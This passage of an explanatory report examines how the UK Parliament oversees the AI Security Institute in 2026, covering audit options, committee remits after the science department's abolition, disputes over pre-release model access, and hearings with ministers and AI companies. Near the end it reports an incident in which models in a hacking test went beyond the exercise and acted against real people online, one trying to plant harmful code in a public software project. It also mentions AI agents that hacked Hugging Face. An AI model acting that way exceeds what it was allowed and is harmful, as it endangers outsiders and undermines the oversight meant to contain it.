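The NAO might also need outside help to judge how good the tests were. It began building methods for auditing AI in 2025 and does not expect such audits to be routine until the 2030s. Those methods are for checking public services that use AI, which takes different skills from judging whether a test would detect that a model helps people make biological weapons. The NAO could hire independent specialists, but many of the best qualified people work for AI companies or have worked for the institute.

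Davies could also choose a short investigation, which the NAO sometimes carries out to establish the facts about a particular concern without reaching an overall verdict on value for money. Such an investigation could compare the access companies had promised with the access they had given.

### Secrecy and the nuclear spending committee

Secrecy would hinder the publication of the auditors' work more than the work itself. The NAO already audits the intelligence agencies' accounts, so it has experience of handling secret material. Its rights of access should cover the institute's unpublished test results and its access agreements with developers, because the institute holds both. Those rights do not extend to the companies' own files, so auditors would probably not find a danger that a developer had discovered and kept from the institute.

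Publishing would be more difficult because the government treats the access agreements as commercially sensitive, and a full account of a failed safeguard might help someone exploit it. Davies could publish totals without naming companies, but there are so few leading developers that readers might guess which one he meant. If he left out much more, the Public Accounts Committee would have little to discuss at a public hearing.

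The government has faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons. In June 2026 it agreed to seek a new House of Commons committee to examine spending on the "Defence Nuclear Enterprise", the programmes and organisations that maintain Britain's nuclear deterrent. The Public Accounts Committee had recommended a change in a 2024 report. According to the Cabinet Office's *Parliamentary scrutiny of the Defence Nuclear Enterprise* (2026), the new committee would give MPs a formal forum for considering NAO reports on these programmes, under controls suited to highly sensitive work. Creating it would require the approval of the Commons but not an Act.

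The plan is useful here because it separates MPs' access to secret information from the public's. If a small group of MPs can read an auditor's report on nuclear submarines, it is hard to see why they could not read one on tests of AI models. A separate committee for the institute would be excessive, however, because the nuclear programmes cost billions of pounds a year and the institute has £60 million. It might need one private hearing every year or two. The Public Accounts Committee could perhaps hold these hearings and produce a short public report with a confidential annex.

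MPs should not copy the nuclear committee's appointment process, in which the prime minister would choose the members. The institute now belongs to the department that supports the prime minister, so under the same arrangement he would choose the MPs who examined part of his own operation.

A more immediate difficulty is that there appears to be no NAO report on the institute, whereas the nuclear committee would have NAO reports to read. The Public Accounts Committee could suggest a report on the institute to Davies at any time, and he could begin without waiting for ministers to agree or Parliament to pass an AI bill.

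## The abolition of the science department and the question of which committee is responsible

Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 and the next day announced the abolition of DSIT, which was less than three and a half years old. Baroness Smith, the leader of the House of Lords, set out the changes on his behalf in a written statement, as Markson reported in *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet* (2026).

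Ministers divided DSIT's work among three departments. Science and innovation went to the business department, which became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service went to the culture department. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet of 22 July, the Cabinet Office took over the institute, AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector. Cyber security policy went to the culture department and, according to the news site The Record, this separated it from AI security for the first time. If the institute warns that a new model is unusually good at hacking, MPs may now have to question two departments to find out what the government did about it.

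Peers questioned a minister about the plan almost at once. One called it a "phenomenal waste of time", which City AM used as the title of its article, and another warned that "12 months is an eternity in AI". The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, objected that such reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds. It saw little reason to dismantle a department whose focus and expertise had improved on earlier arrangements.

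### The Cabinet Office and the new Office inside it

Burnham also created an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. It brings together 10 Downing Street, a new unit for regional growth called No.10 North, and the parts of the Cabinet Office that directly serve the prime minister and Cabinet. Dame Antonia Romeo, the cabinet secretary and head of the civil service, leads it. Its political leader is Louise Haigh, the first secretary of state, according to Smith's statement. The Institute for Government, a think tank whose commission had recommended an office of this kind in 2024, welcomed this half of the reorganisation but criticised the other.

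The Office contains a new AI Taskforce, which has little in common with the Taskforce of 2023 except the name. Its remit is to direct and carry out the government's AI strategy, transform public services and increase growth. Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, chairs it and reports directly to the prime minister. Narayan leads it as AI minister and attends Cabinet. The Taskforce reports to him and Romeo, according to the UK government's 24 July press release, *AI to power change at the heart of government*.

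Official documents differ on where the institute went. Smith's statement and the fact sheet put it in the Cabinet Office. The press release put it in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, and Computer Weekly reported that Ruth Anderson, the minister who answered peers' questions, did the same. The simplest reading is that both are right, and that the institute sits in the new Office, which is part of the Cabinet Office. Haigh's formal title in the UK government's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) is Minister for the Cabinet Office. The institute's page on the government website gives the Cabinet Office as its parent, and a Cabinet Office spokesperson answered journalists' questions about Anthropic in September.

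The press release mentions the institute separately from the Taskforce, so the institute does not appear to be part of it, but Narayan is responsible for both. In DSIT, one director general had overseen both the promotion of AI and the testing of its dangers. The reorganisation has kept these responsibilities together and moved them closer to the prime minister.

The department matters more to Parliament than the Office does, because accounts and accounting officers belong to departments. In December 2025 Catherine Little was the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary, while the cabinet secretary led the whole civil service. If ministers have kept those two roles separate, the official who answers to the Public Accounts Committee for the institute's spending does not run the Office that the institute belongs to. None of the July announcements named the accounting officer.

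Committee chairs had to ask ministers for basic information about the reorganisation. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Letter to the Secretary of State* (2026), sent on 22 July, Byrne asked Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, for a full list of the new department's policy areas, teams, ministers and budgets. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Correspondence from Chair to Cabinet Office* (2026), sent on 3 August, Onwurah told Reynolds, Haigh and the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, that the only list she had seen of which DSIT teams were going where was in the press, and that ministers had not confirmed it.

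She asked for an answer by 21 August, according to Markson's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026). The three ministers replied jointly by letter on 8 September, 18 days late and a week before her committee was due to hold a hearing on the subject. For seven weeks, the committee that had covered the institute could not get an official account of what was happening to the department the institute came from.

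### What the Commons changed in September

Select committees do not automatically change when departments do. Each departmental committee's remit is set out in the House of Commons' standing orders, the rules the House makes for itself, and the House must amend them to change a remit. In practice the government decides whether and how to make these changes, according to the Hansard Society's *What happens to Select Committees when Government Departments change?*. This gives a prime minister who reorganises departments a large say in which MPs will examine the result.

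The amendments were due before the Commons on Monday 14 September, according to Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026), published the day before. The Business and Trade Committee became the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, covering the enlarged business department. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee became the Science and Technology Committee. Its formal remit shrank from a department responsible for billions of pounds of research spending to the Government Office for Science, a small office that advises ministers on scientific evidence. The committee had the same narrow remit before Sunak created DSIT in 2023.

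Onwurah had received assurances over the summer that her committee's work would continue, and the committee survived and she still chairs it. But no minister had promised her that its remit would stay the same. The institute was now outside the new remits of both her committee and the business committee, because neither includes the Cabinet Office.

### Who covers the Cabinet Office

The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee is the closest thing the Cabinet Office has to a departmental committee. Standing Order No. 146 defines the committee's work by subject rather than by department. The committee considers the quality of administration in civil service departments, other civil service matters, constitutional affairs, and reports from the ombudsmen who investigate complaints about public services. The Cabinet Office gets most of the committee's attention because it manages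 the civil service and handles many constitutional matters.

The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee runs a continuing inquiry into the Cabinet Office. In December 2025 the committee, chaired by Simon Hoare, questioned Little and Darren Jones, then the senior Cabinet Office minister (transcript, *The work of the Cabinet Office*, 2025). Romeo made her first select committee appearance as cabinet secretary on 15 June 2026 and took 128 numbered questions (*The work of the Cabinet Office*, 2026). Both hearings took place while the institute was still in DSIT, and the committee does not appear to have examined the institute since the move.

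The committee would have a reasonable basis for doing so, since it studies how Whitehall is run and the institute's staff are civil servants. It could usefully ask whether a unit in the prime minister's own office is free to publish findings that embarrass him, who approves the publication of test results, and whether that changed in July. It would be less well placed to scrutinise the tests themselves. Its work concerns the quality of administration, so its MPs and staff have had little reason to learn how to judge whether a model was properly tested for help with biological weapons.

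The Intelligence and Security Committee looks like another candidate because so much of the institute's work is secret. Its nine members are MPs and peers who can see classified material, and it oversees MI5, MI6 and GCHQ under the Justice and Security Act 2013. It can examine other government work on intelligence and security only if that work is listed in a memorandum it has agreed with the prime minister.

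The original memorandum is ten years older than the institute. It covers two Cabinet Office units, the Joint Intelligence Organisation and the National Security Secretariat, and nothing suggests that ministers have since added the institute. Moving into the same department as those units does not bring the institute under the committee's oversight. Members can ask GCHQ what intelligence it gives the institute and how it uses the results, but they have no right to ask de Zoete the same questions.

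Burnham and the committee could agree to extend the memorandum without an Act. That would give a few parliamentarians access to test results that other committees are unlikely to see. But the prime minister nominates the committee's members, a drawback it shares with the proposed nuclear spending committee, and he can keep sensitive material out of its published reports.

| Committee | Formal remit since September 2026 | Connection with the institute |
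|---|---|---|
| Science committee | Government Office for Science | None in its remit; it covered DSIT until the department closed |
| Business committee | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade | Narayan is also a minister in that department |
| Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee | Administration, the civil service and the constitution | Regularly questions Cabinet Office ministers and officials |
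| Public Accounts Committee | Spending by every department | Can examine the institute's spending, usually after an NAO report |
| Intelligence and Security Committee | The intelligence agencies and other work listed in a memorandum | Can examine the agencies' side of joint work |

The reorganisation did not affect the Public Accounts Committee or the NAO, which cover every department. House of Lords committees are also unaffected because each covers a subject rather than a department. The Lords committee that questioned Hogarth in 2023 could still call him back.

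### How the other committees carry on

The science and business committees have both taken an interest in the institute since July. The Cabinet Office is outside their remits, but they have several ways to pursue that interest.

The business committee's best argument is Narayan's joint post, which Civil Service World's *Louise Haigh given key centre-of-government role as Andy Burnham names cabinet* listed among the July appointments. In a letter of 22 July, which Beyond the Vote's *Letter to the Secretary of State* (2026) summarises, Byrne told Reynolds that the committee was aware Narayan would sit across both departments. Byrne can invite Narayan as one of the business department's own ministers, and it would look odd for Narayan to discuss AI and economic growth but refuse to discuss AI safety. But the institute's papers belong to the Cabinet Office, whichever role Narayan is acting in.

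Committees can also choose a broad subject, as the business committee did for its inquiry into AI safety, which led to a report, *Guardrails for Growth*, in November. The report began with the economy, citing estimates that AI could make Britain up to £400 billion richer after ten years, and argued that businesses would adopt AI more readily if it was safe. This gave the MPs a reason to consider the institute's work, as the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* shows. Almost any committee could find a similar reason, since AI also affects schools, hospitals and the armed forces.

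But committees mostly rely on people agreeing to help. Ministers seldom want to be seen refusing an invitation, and under the Osmotherly Rules they normally let a committee hear from the official it asks for. On this basis, the science committee has continued to examine subjects far beyond the Government Office for Science. According to the Science and Technology Committee's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026), the government replied in October to the committee's June report on digital government. The committee had also written to the health secretary about a contract with the American data company Palantir. Nobody seems to have told Onwurah that these subjects were now outside her remit.

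A committee can demand people and papers only within its field of inquiry. Outside that remit it must rely on goodwill, which is little help when a witness does not want to come. If Byrne or Onwurah formally ordered the institute to hand over its access agreements with AI companies, ministers could reply that the Cabinet Office is outside the committee's remit. The committee might still win the argument by pointing to the subject of its inquiry, but it would have to do so before asking the House for support. By the autumn, the business committee was already in dispute with the institute over its evidence.

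Each committee could also assume that another is scrutinising the institute. The immediate risk was duplication, since both chairs wrote about the institute in the first ten days of September. But both committees could stop scrutinising it when AI is less prominent in the news, because their formal duties do not require them to continue.

### The hearing of 15 September

The science committee held its hearing on the end of DSIT on Tuesday 15 September, the morning after the planned change to its remit. It called six witnesses in three pairs, as the notice for the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026) set out:

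- Alex Thomas of the Institute for Government and Simon Kaye of Re:State, another think tank, on the organisation of government;
- Sir Paul Nurse, president of the Royal Society, and Alicia Greated of the Campaign for Science and Engineering, on research;
- Laura Gilbert of the Tony Blair Institute and Dom Hallas of the Startup Coalition, which represents young technology companies.

The committee expected to discuss AI policy and the new Taskforce, but its notice did not mention the institute. The choice of witnesses also suggests that the hearing was mainly about how the reorganisation affected people outside government who had dealt with DSIT. The list included no minister, Cabinet Office official or member of the institute's staff, so MPs could hear informed opinions about who was now accountable for AI but could not get a commitment from the people accountable for it.

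Gilbert used to run the government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, a team that had itself moved between departments. In July she said, in a comment quoted by Computer Weekly, that the new reorganisation had come "the very week" that people affected by the last one finally completed their move. In the same article, Computer Weekly asked whether Narayan had a full picture of his responsibilities, and "who he reports to and in what order". The question was fair, since Narayan has Haigh above him in one department and Reynolds in the other, and the Taskforce chairman reports directly to the prime minister.

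Onwurah's committee had already blamed delays to the government's digital plans partly on the 2024 transfer of the Government Digital Service from the Cabinet Office to DSIT, in a June report quoted in Trendall's *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns* (2026). The MPs thought the Cabinet Office should have kept the work, because every department depends on digital services. One could make much the same case for AI, and Onwurah accepted that the idea of spreading technology policy across government "has merit". She was more worried that urgent matters would be overlooked during the move. One of her two examples was the "Hugging Face breakout", an incident involving a company that hosts AI models.

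The hearing was a one-off session outside any formal inquiry. The Science and Technology Committee's page for this work, *Machinery of government changes* (2026), lists the transcripts and the ministers' letter but no report, so ministers had no recommendations to answer. All Onwurah had from ministers was their letter of 8 September, sent before the witnesses spoke.

### Closeness to the prime minister

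Burnham has some evidence that the new arrangement works. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, he told the Liaison Committee on 30 November that he "had to be persuaded" to appoint an AI minister to the Cabinet and was now "extremely relieved" that he had. He credited Narayan with greatly improving his colleagues' understanding of AI. The institute's directors sent Burnham their letter over a weekend, and he read from it to MPs on the Monday. If the institute had still been in DSIT, the warning would probably have gone through the department before reaching Downing Street, and someone might have softened it.

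The institute also needs help that only senior politicians can give. In October the White House reversed a ban on British access to the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other American companies. Without access to models, the institute would have little work for any committee to scrutinise. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* reported that the reversal followed lobbying by Narayan. This does not prove that the lobbying caused the reversal, but a minister who attends Cabinet is more likely to be heard in Washington than the director of a unit with 200 staff.

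These benefits seem to come mostly from Narayan's rank and Burnham's interest, and much less from the institute's place in the Cabinet Office. A science secretary strongly committed to AI safety could have done some of the same lobbying. Moving AI to the centre of government also did not immediately give ministers a better forum for discussing it. In early September Burnham cut the number of Cabinet committees from 12 to seven and abolished the one for digital and technology policy. He did not announce a new one on AI until the end of November.

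The disadvantages are harder to see because they consist of things that might not happen, such as the publication of an awkward finding. The institute now works for Burnham, the politician with the most to lose from one. He has also put it at the centre of his diplomacy. It is to publish proposed international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami, and he has offered its expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street. If the institute found that a company central to those plans had behaved badly, its directors would have to tell a prime minister who needed the company's cooperation. He might still publish the finding. He published the directors' November letter, which offered little reassurance, but it also supported what he wanted to tell MPs that day.

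MPs will also find it harder to question the person in charge. The science secretary's yearly hearing covered one department, but the Liaison Committee questions the prime minister only a few times a year and must cover the whole government.

Parliament's loss should not be overstated. The science committee had clear responsibility for the institute, but under Onwurah it went nearly two years without holding a hearing specifically about it. Select committees have arguably shown more interest in the institute since July than they did when one of them was in charge. That is probably because of the run of alarming events in 2026, and the interest may fade. A committee with a settled remit would at least have a duty to return to the subject in a quiet year.

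MPs could amend the standing orders again to give one committee explicit responsibility for the institute, while leaving it in the Cabinet Office with its direct line to Burnham. This would need only one vote, without an Act. But the government usually decides when the House considers such changes, so the prime minister would in effect have to invite closer scrutiny of his own office.

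## MPs' attempts to question the institute, September and October 2026

The Business and Trade Committee began asking to meet the institute in July 2026, while DSIT still existed or very soon afterwards, and waited until September for an answer. On 8 July it questioned Narayan and two other ministers, whom Byrne introduced as the "final panel" of an inquiry, according to the transcript of *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). This was probably the hearing at which Narayan said that three developers had given the institute their recent models before release.

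### Byrne's complaint and de Zoete's reply

On 7 September Byrne complained to de Zoete that the request for a meeting had not been confirmed until that week. The institute had then proposed a date during the party conference recess, when MPs would be away. Byrne told him the meeting was central to the evidence the committee needed to finish its inquiry, and that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". He asked for a date in a week when the Commons was sitting, and a reply by 15 September.

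Between the committee's request and Byrne's letter, the institute moved to a new department, got a new director and dealt with a serious incident in its own testing. That might excuse a late meeting, but somebody could still have acknowledged the request. Byrne had asked only for a meeting, not a formal hearing, and he did not threaten to summon anyone.

De Zoete's reply, which became public later in September, included disclosures about Anthropic. The company had launched a new model, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September. The Financial Times then reported that Anthropic had declined to let the institute test it first, although similar American organisations had received it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* noted that Anthropic had never before left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Anthropic had offered the model only to approved partners,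 and with relaxed safeguards. Having few users makes a problem easier to contain, but weaker safeguards give outsiders more reason to test the model.

Ministers had been proud of the institute's access to AI models. In June a minister told peers that it was one of "only a handful of organisations" to have Mythos and Fable before their release, according to the Lords proceedings. In August Narayan told Reuters that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. Ed Davey's question to Burnham about the missing model was therefore awkward. The Cabinet Office told LBC that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only the week before.

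De Zoete gave Byrne a clearer answer. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that he wrote that Anthropic had said when it released Mythos 5.1 that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". The institute is outside the US, so it cannot have tested the model before release. De Zoete also confirmed that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before the public could use it. Byrne's letter of 7 September had asked only for a date, so either de Zoete volunteered this information or the committee had raised Anthropic separately.

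De Zoete answered carefully, passing on what Anthropic had said and adding that the institute spoke daily with the company and others. The passages quoted in ITPro and The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* don't explain why Anthropic withheld the model, whether the institute had asked for it, or whether the institute might receive it later. De Zoete's wording suggests that Anthropic had not singled out Britain. That is only slightly reassuring, because a rule excluding all foreign testers fits the "wider protectionist shift" among American companies that British officials had told the Financial Times they feared.

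### The reported White House request

On 22 September, Anthropic released another model, Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released two more, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, both unnamed. The official said that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

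If that is true, it is odd that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release a few weeks earlier. Both accounts could be true if American officials had examined Astra first and then let OpenAI share it with Britain. On that reading, the White House was asking to test models first and had not banned British testing outright. But if a model is about to go on sale, even a short delay can mean that the institute tests it only after the public has it. The institute might also have to test the public version, whereas developers sometimes switch off their misuse filters for the institute so that it can measure a model's full capabilities.

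Neither company answered ITPro's questions about the report. A spokesperson for the institute neither confirmed nor denied the report, but said that the institute continued to work closely with the US government, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Narayan addressed the subject on 12 October in a speech at Imperial College London and in a written statement to Parliament. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) wrote that ministers had spent several weeks working with the companies and the US government so that the institute could "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The talks took place at venues including the King's gathering of AI developers at Dumfries House in Scotland and the United Nations in New York. He confirmed that the institute was now testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon".

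The only model Narayan named, Gemini, was not one of those in dispute, because it is made by Google and Politico's report was about OpenAI and Anthropic. The word "including" allows for other models, but MPs could not tell from his statement whether the institute had received Opus 5.5 or the two new GPT-6 models. "Retain" also implies that Britain had never lost its access. The Indian Express pointed out that ministers had never confirmed a loss of access beyond the one Anthropic model in de Zoete's letter. LBC later described the outcome as the White House reversing a ban.

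| Model | Did the institute test it before release? | Who said so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos and Fable | Yes | A minister, to the House of Lords in June |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | The Cabinet Office, and de Zoete in his letter to Byrne |
| Mythos 5.1 | No | De Zoete, citing Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Reportedly not | Politico's anonymous sources |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Tests under way on 12 October | Narayan, in his written statement |

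Narayan told reporters he was very confident that the institute would be able to test the latest models, but said that a country relying on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". His caution seems right, because the institute's access now depends on the companies' goodwill and the American government's permission, and Parliament has no authority over either.

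A month later, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, still wrote that the institute's way of working had been under threat. They also think the institute has been highly effective and has found dozens of weaknesses in models before release.

### Onwurah's questions to the minister

Onwurah had raised the same weakness on 4 September, in the letter to Narayan that also dealt with Matt Clifford and ARIA. Her starting point was the July incident in which several of OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) hacked Hugging Face. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's published copy of the letter sets out what she wanted to know:

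- what the incident meant for Britain's approach to AI safety;
- what rules required anyone to report such incidents, and whether Narayan thought them adequate;
- what the government had discussed with developers about stopping AI systems from bypassing their controls, and how confident it was in the developers' own tests;
- whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient, or ministers were considering new legal requirements.

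She asked for a reply by 18 September and said she intended to publish it. Chris McDonald replied to her about ARIA that day. Narayan does not appear to have published a reply to the questions about AI safety.

Narayan had already partly answered the last question in his August interview with Reuters, when he said that ministers would consider regulation if the voluntary arrangements no longer protected the public. That is a reasonable position, but it leaves Onwurah's question open, since she was in effect asking whether the Hugging Face incident had shown that they no longer did. Narayan did not say what evidence would persuade him. Greg Clark's committee had asked ministers in 2024 to state in advance what would make them legislate, but they had not done so, which made this exchange harder to follow.

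His written statement of 12 October addressed some of the same issues but did not mention her letter. He told MPs that Britain could not rely solely on companies to assess the risks of their own products. The government was drawing up plans for responding when AI agents cause serious harm, and was considering how a cyber security bill, then in the House of Lords, could help to identify and report "near misses". This suggests that the government thought the existing reporting rules were not good enough, from which Onwurah could infer an answer to her second question. He gave no view on the voluntary commitments.

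### The hearing of 13 October

Byrne's committee called its hearing on 22 September, the day of the new releases from Anthropic and OpenAI. It wrote to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and gave them a week to confirm that they would come. LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns* reported that MPs planned to ask whether developers should have to submit their models to independent tests before release, and whether they would accept compulsory reporting of serious incidents. Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026) reported that the committee's ten written questions also covered the institute's access to models and training data, and the personal responsibility of executives who approve a release.

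The witnesses appeared in three panels. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic went first and explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave. MPs then put this evidence to representatives of the four companies and asked how they worked with the institute. The institute and senior officials appeared last, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

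De Zoete spoke for the institute and Cat Little for the Cabinet Office. Both attended although neither worked for a department within the committee's remit. Infobae described Little as the Cabinet Office's most senior official, which suggests that she remained its permanent secretary after Antonia Romeo took charge of the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, and that Little is probably the accounting officer who answers for the institute's spending.

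De Zoete acknowledged that the institute could not stop a company from releasing a model, even if the institute considered it dangerous. He said it did not certify, approve or reject models. When MPs asked Little whether the whole system was voluntary, she said that it was for the moment.

None of this was new policy, but it was useful for MPs to hear the director admit plainly what it meant for a dangerous model. Little's "for the moment" left slightly more room for change than ministers' general statements about existing regulators since July 2025. Byrne concluded that officials had admitted the government "has still not decided how or when it will act".

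The rules for officials' evidence would have prevented de Zoete from giving his own opinion on whether the law should let somebody stop such a release, and Infobae's account does not include one. The company witnesses were free to give their opinions, and two of them wanted binding rules. Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic told MPs that voluntary commitments were not enough. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI said that some elements should be compulsory, starting with incident reporting, and that relying entirely on voluntary commitments was not a good long-term plan. Owen Larter of Google DeepMind would not endorse a legal framework and said the company's priority was standards. Rob Sherman of Meta welcomed the fact that Britain already had sector regulators.

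MPs could therefore learn what Anthropic and OpenAI thought about regulating Anthropic and OpenAI, but not what the government's own expert thought.

They also asked what the companies would do if the institute or the intelligence agencies warned them that a model was dangerous. Duff Gordon said OpenAI would look into the warning at once and could halt the model's training or release, as TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reported. Booth-Smith said Anthropic would withdraw a model if an agency gave it convincing evidence. Both said their companies could not always switch off a model that another company was running on its own computers.

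These promises were welcome, but the companies would decide what counted as convincing. A peer said in June that Anthropic had already released Mythos and Fable despite the weaknesses the institute found. Anthropic may have thought, perhaps rightly, that the weaknesses were too minor to justify a delay.

Duff Gordon gave a better example of restraint when he said OpenAI had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't refuse enough", according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. He offered this as proof that the company took safety seriously. It is evidence of that, since cancelling a finished model is presumably expensive, but OpenAI made the decision about its own model itself.

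While the companies were giving evidence, the head of MI5, Ken McCallum, was nearby, presenting his annual assessment of threats. He said the misuse of AI that worried him most was its potential to help people make biological weapons, though this had not yet happened. Byrne told the magazine Wired that the contrast between this warning and Little's admission summed up the state of British regulation. The hearing also showed how far the four companies disagreed, as Byrne had wanted.

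The day after the hearing, the committee announced that it had opened a new inquiry into AI adoption, safety and governance, with no fixed end date. The committee said it would use hearings, letters and visits, track ministers' commitments and return to questions that witnesses had not answered. It could call de Zoete back without opening another inquiry. Its first report, in November, drew on the October evidence.

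### The incident in the institute's own testing

MPs seem to have shown much less interest in an incident at the institute in late July. Its researchers were measuring how well seven AI models could complete a hacking exercise on a simulated network. In 10 of the 122 runs, the models went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the internet, according to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026). Staff identified 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, a model tried to get harmful code into a public software project, but the project's maintainer rejected it. The institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

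Staff had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, so the models had not escaped from a sealed system. The behaviour began on 25 July. The security team first noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour.

The institute published its account on 4 August with a 35-page technical report, Cyber Daily reported. It had already informed GitHub, the code-sharing website where much of the activity took place. The two worked together to remove what the models had left behind and to notify the users the models had contacted. GitHub confirmed that some of the models' actions had broken its terms of service. The institute also contacted other affected parties. Its account mentions neither ministers nor Parliament, though ministers presumably knew. It may have been unclear which minister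 an MP should ask. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, still described the institute as part of DSIT on 6 August, two weeks after Burnham had moved it.

The institute's own staff reviewed all 122 runs, using automated searches and reading by hand, and began checking older tests for similar behaviour they might have missed. They openly acknowledged their mistakes. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. Nobody had monitored the test as it ran or told the models what they must not do online. In some runs, a badly written instruction had led a model to treat the exercise as impossible to solve by legitimate means.

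The institute deserves some credit for publishing this much about its own failure within a week. But it also chose what to examine and how to describe it. Its account moves fairly quickly from its own errors to what the incident revealed about AI, which it calls "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover". That is true, but the institute uncovered the behaviour by accident and at some risk to strangers.

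In August the institute said it intended to have METR carry out a third-party review, and that the two were still working out its scope. METR is a research group outside government that also evaluates advanced AI models. It was a sensible choice because it runs similar tests and would know what precautions to expect. METR does not appear to have published a review by early December.

The institute said it was working with Anthropic and OpenAI, the developers of the two models, to investigate further. In September Anthropic published a review of four other incidents in which its models had reached real systems during tests, and said it planned to assess the transcripts from the institute's incident as well. Anthropic is outside government and knows Mythos 5 better than anyone, but it is not a neutral judge of whether its model or the institute's test was more to blame.

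The AI Security Institute's *Blog* (2026) lists several posts on the subject from the autumn. One, on 1 October, described the security changes the institute had made to its tests and the work that remained. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published on 23 October, examined why Mythos 5 had attacked the software project and drew wider lessons about how models behave and how people oversee them. The institute, not METR, did this work, and published it ten days after the hearing, too late for MPs to ask de Zoete about it.

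They had enough material to question him without it. But Onwurah's letter of 4 September, sent a month after the institute disclosed its incident, asked about OpenAI's incident but not the institute's. Byrne's letter three days later did not mention the institute's incident. Narayan's October statement has a section on serious incidents involving AI agents, which names the institute as one of the bodies helping to plan the government's response. He did not tell MPs that the institute had recently had such an incident itself. The accounts of the October hearing by Infobae, LBC and the committee do not mention the institute's incident either, though an MP may well have raised it.

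The test would have been a good subject for a select committee. Without secret intelligence or a technical background, MPs could have asked who had approved the internet access, why nobody was watching, and whether the same people were now deciding that the new precautions were adequate. They could also have asked Narayan, in a one-sentence written question, when METR would report.

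## Parliament's proposals and the government's answer, September to December 2026

Two parliamentary committees published reports on AI law in the autumn of 2026, and both called for a regulator with legal powers over AI companies. Ministers do not appear to have replied to either report by early December. In a statement on AI to a third committee, the prime minister took up some of the same ideas but promised no new law to enforce them.

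### The human rights committee's proposal

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of six MPs and six peers, was the first to publish, releasing *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) on 14 September. Much of the report covers the committee's main concerns, which were discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge a decision that AI has influenced.

Baroness Chakrabarti had asked Narayan in February which regulators could block a dangerous AI system. The committee has now more or less answered her question. In its press notice on Wired-Gov, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the committee said that regulators lack the power to test AI systems before release or to stop the release of one that poses unacceptable risks. Existing laws apply mainly when somebody puts a system to use, so responsibility falls largely on the user rather than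 the designer. The committee added that developers deal with the institute voluntarily and that the institute has no statutory power.

The committee wants a bill that places heavier duties on riskier systems. Some high-risk systems would need advance approval, and Parliament would ban a few uses. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, reported that the 20 recommendations include duties for both developers and the businesses that use their products, and a ban on software that infers people's emotions.

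A single independent oversight body, created by Act of Parliament, would run the new regulatory system, according to Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), three lawyers at the firm Brabners, in *AI & Human Rights*. It would take complaints, monitor harms, write codes of practice and punish companies that broke the rules. It could also test new AI systems before they reached the market and withdraw risky ones.

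In its press notice, the committee gave the institute no part in this scheme and did not explain whether the new body would absorb the institute, consult it or repeat its tests. The institute as it stands would be a poor candidate for the job, because Kyle removed bias from its remit in 2025 and bias is one of the harms that worry this committee most. The committee probably had a separate organisation in mind and left ministers to work out how the two would fit together.

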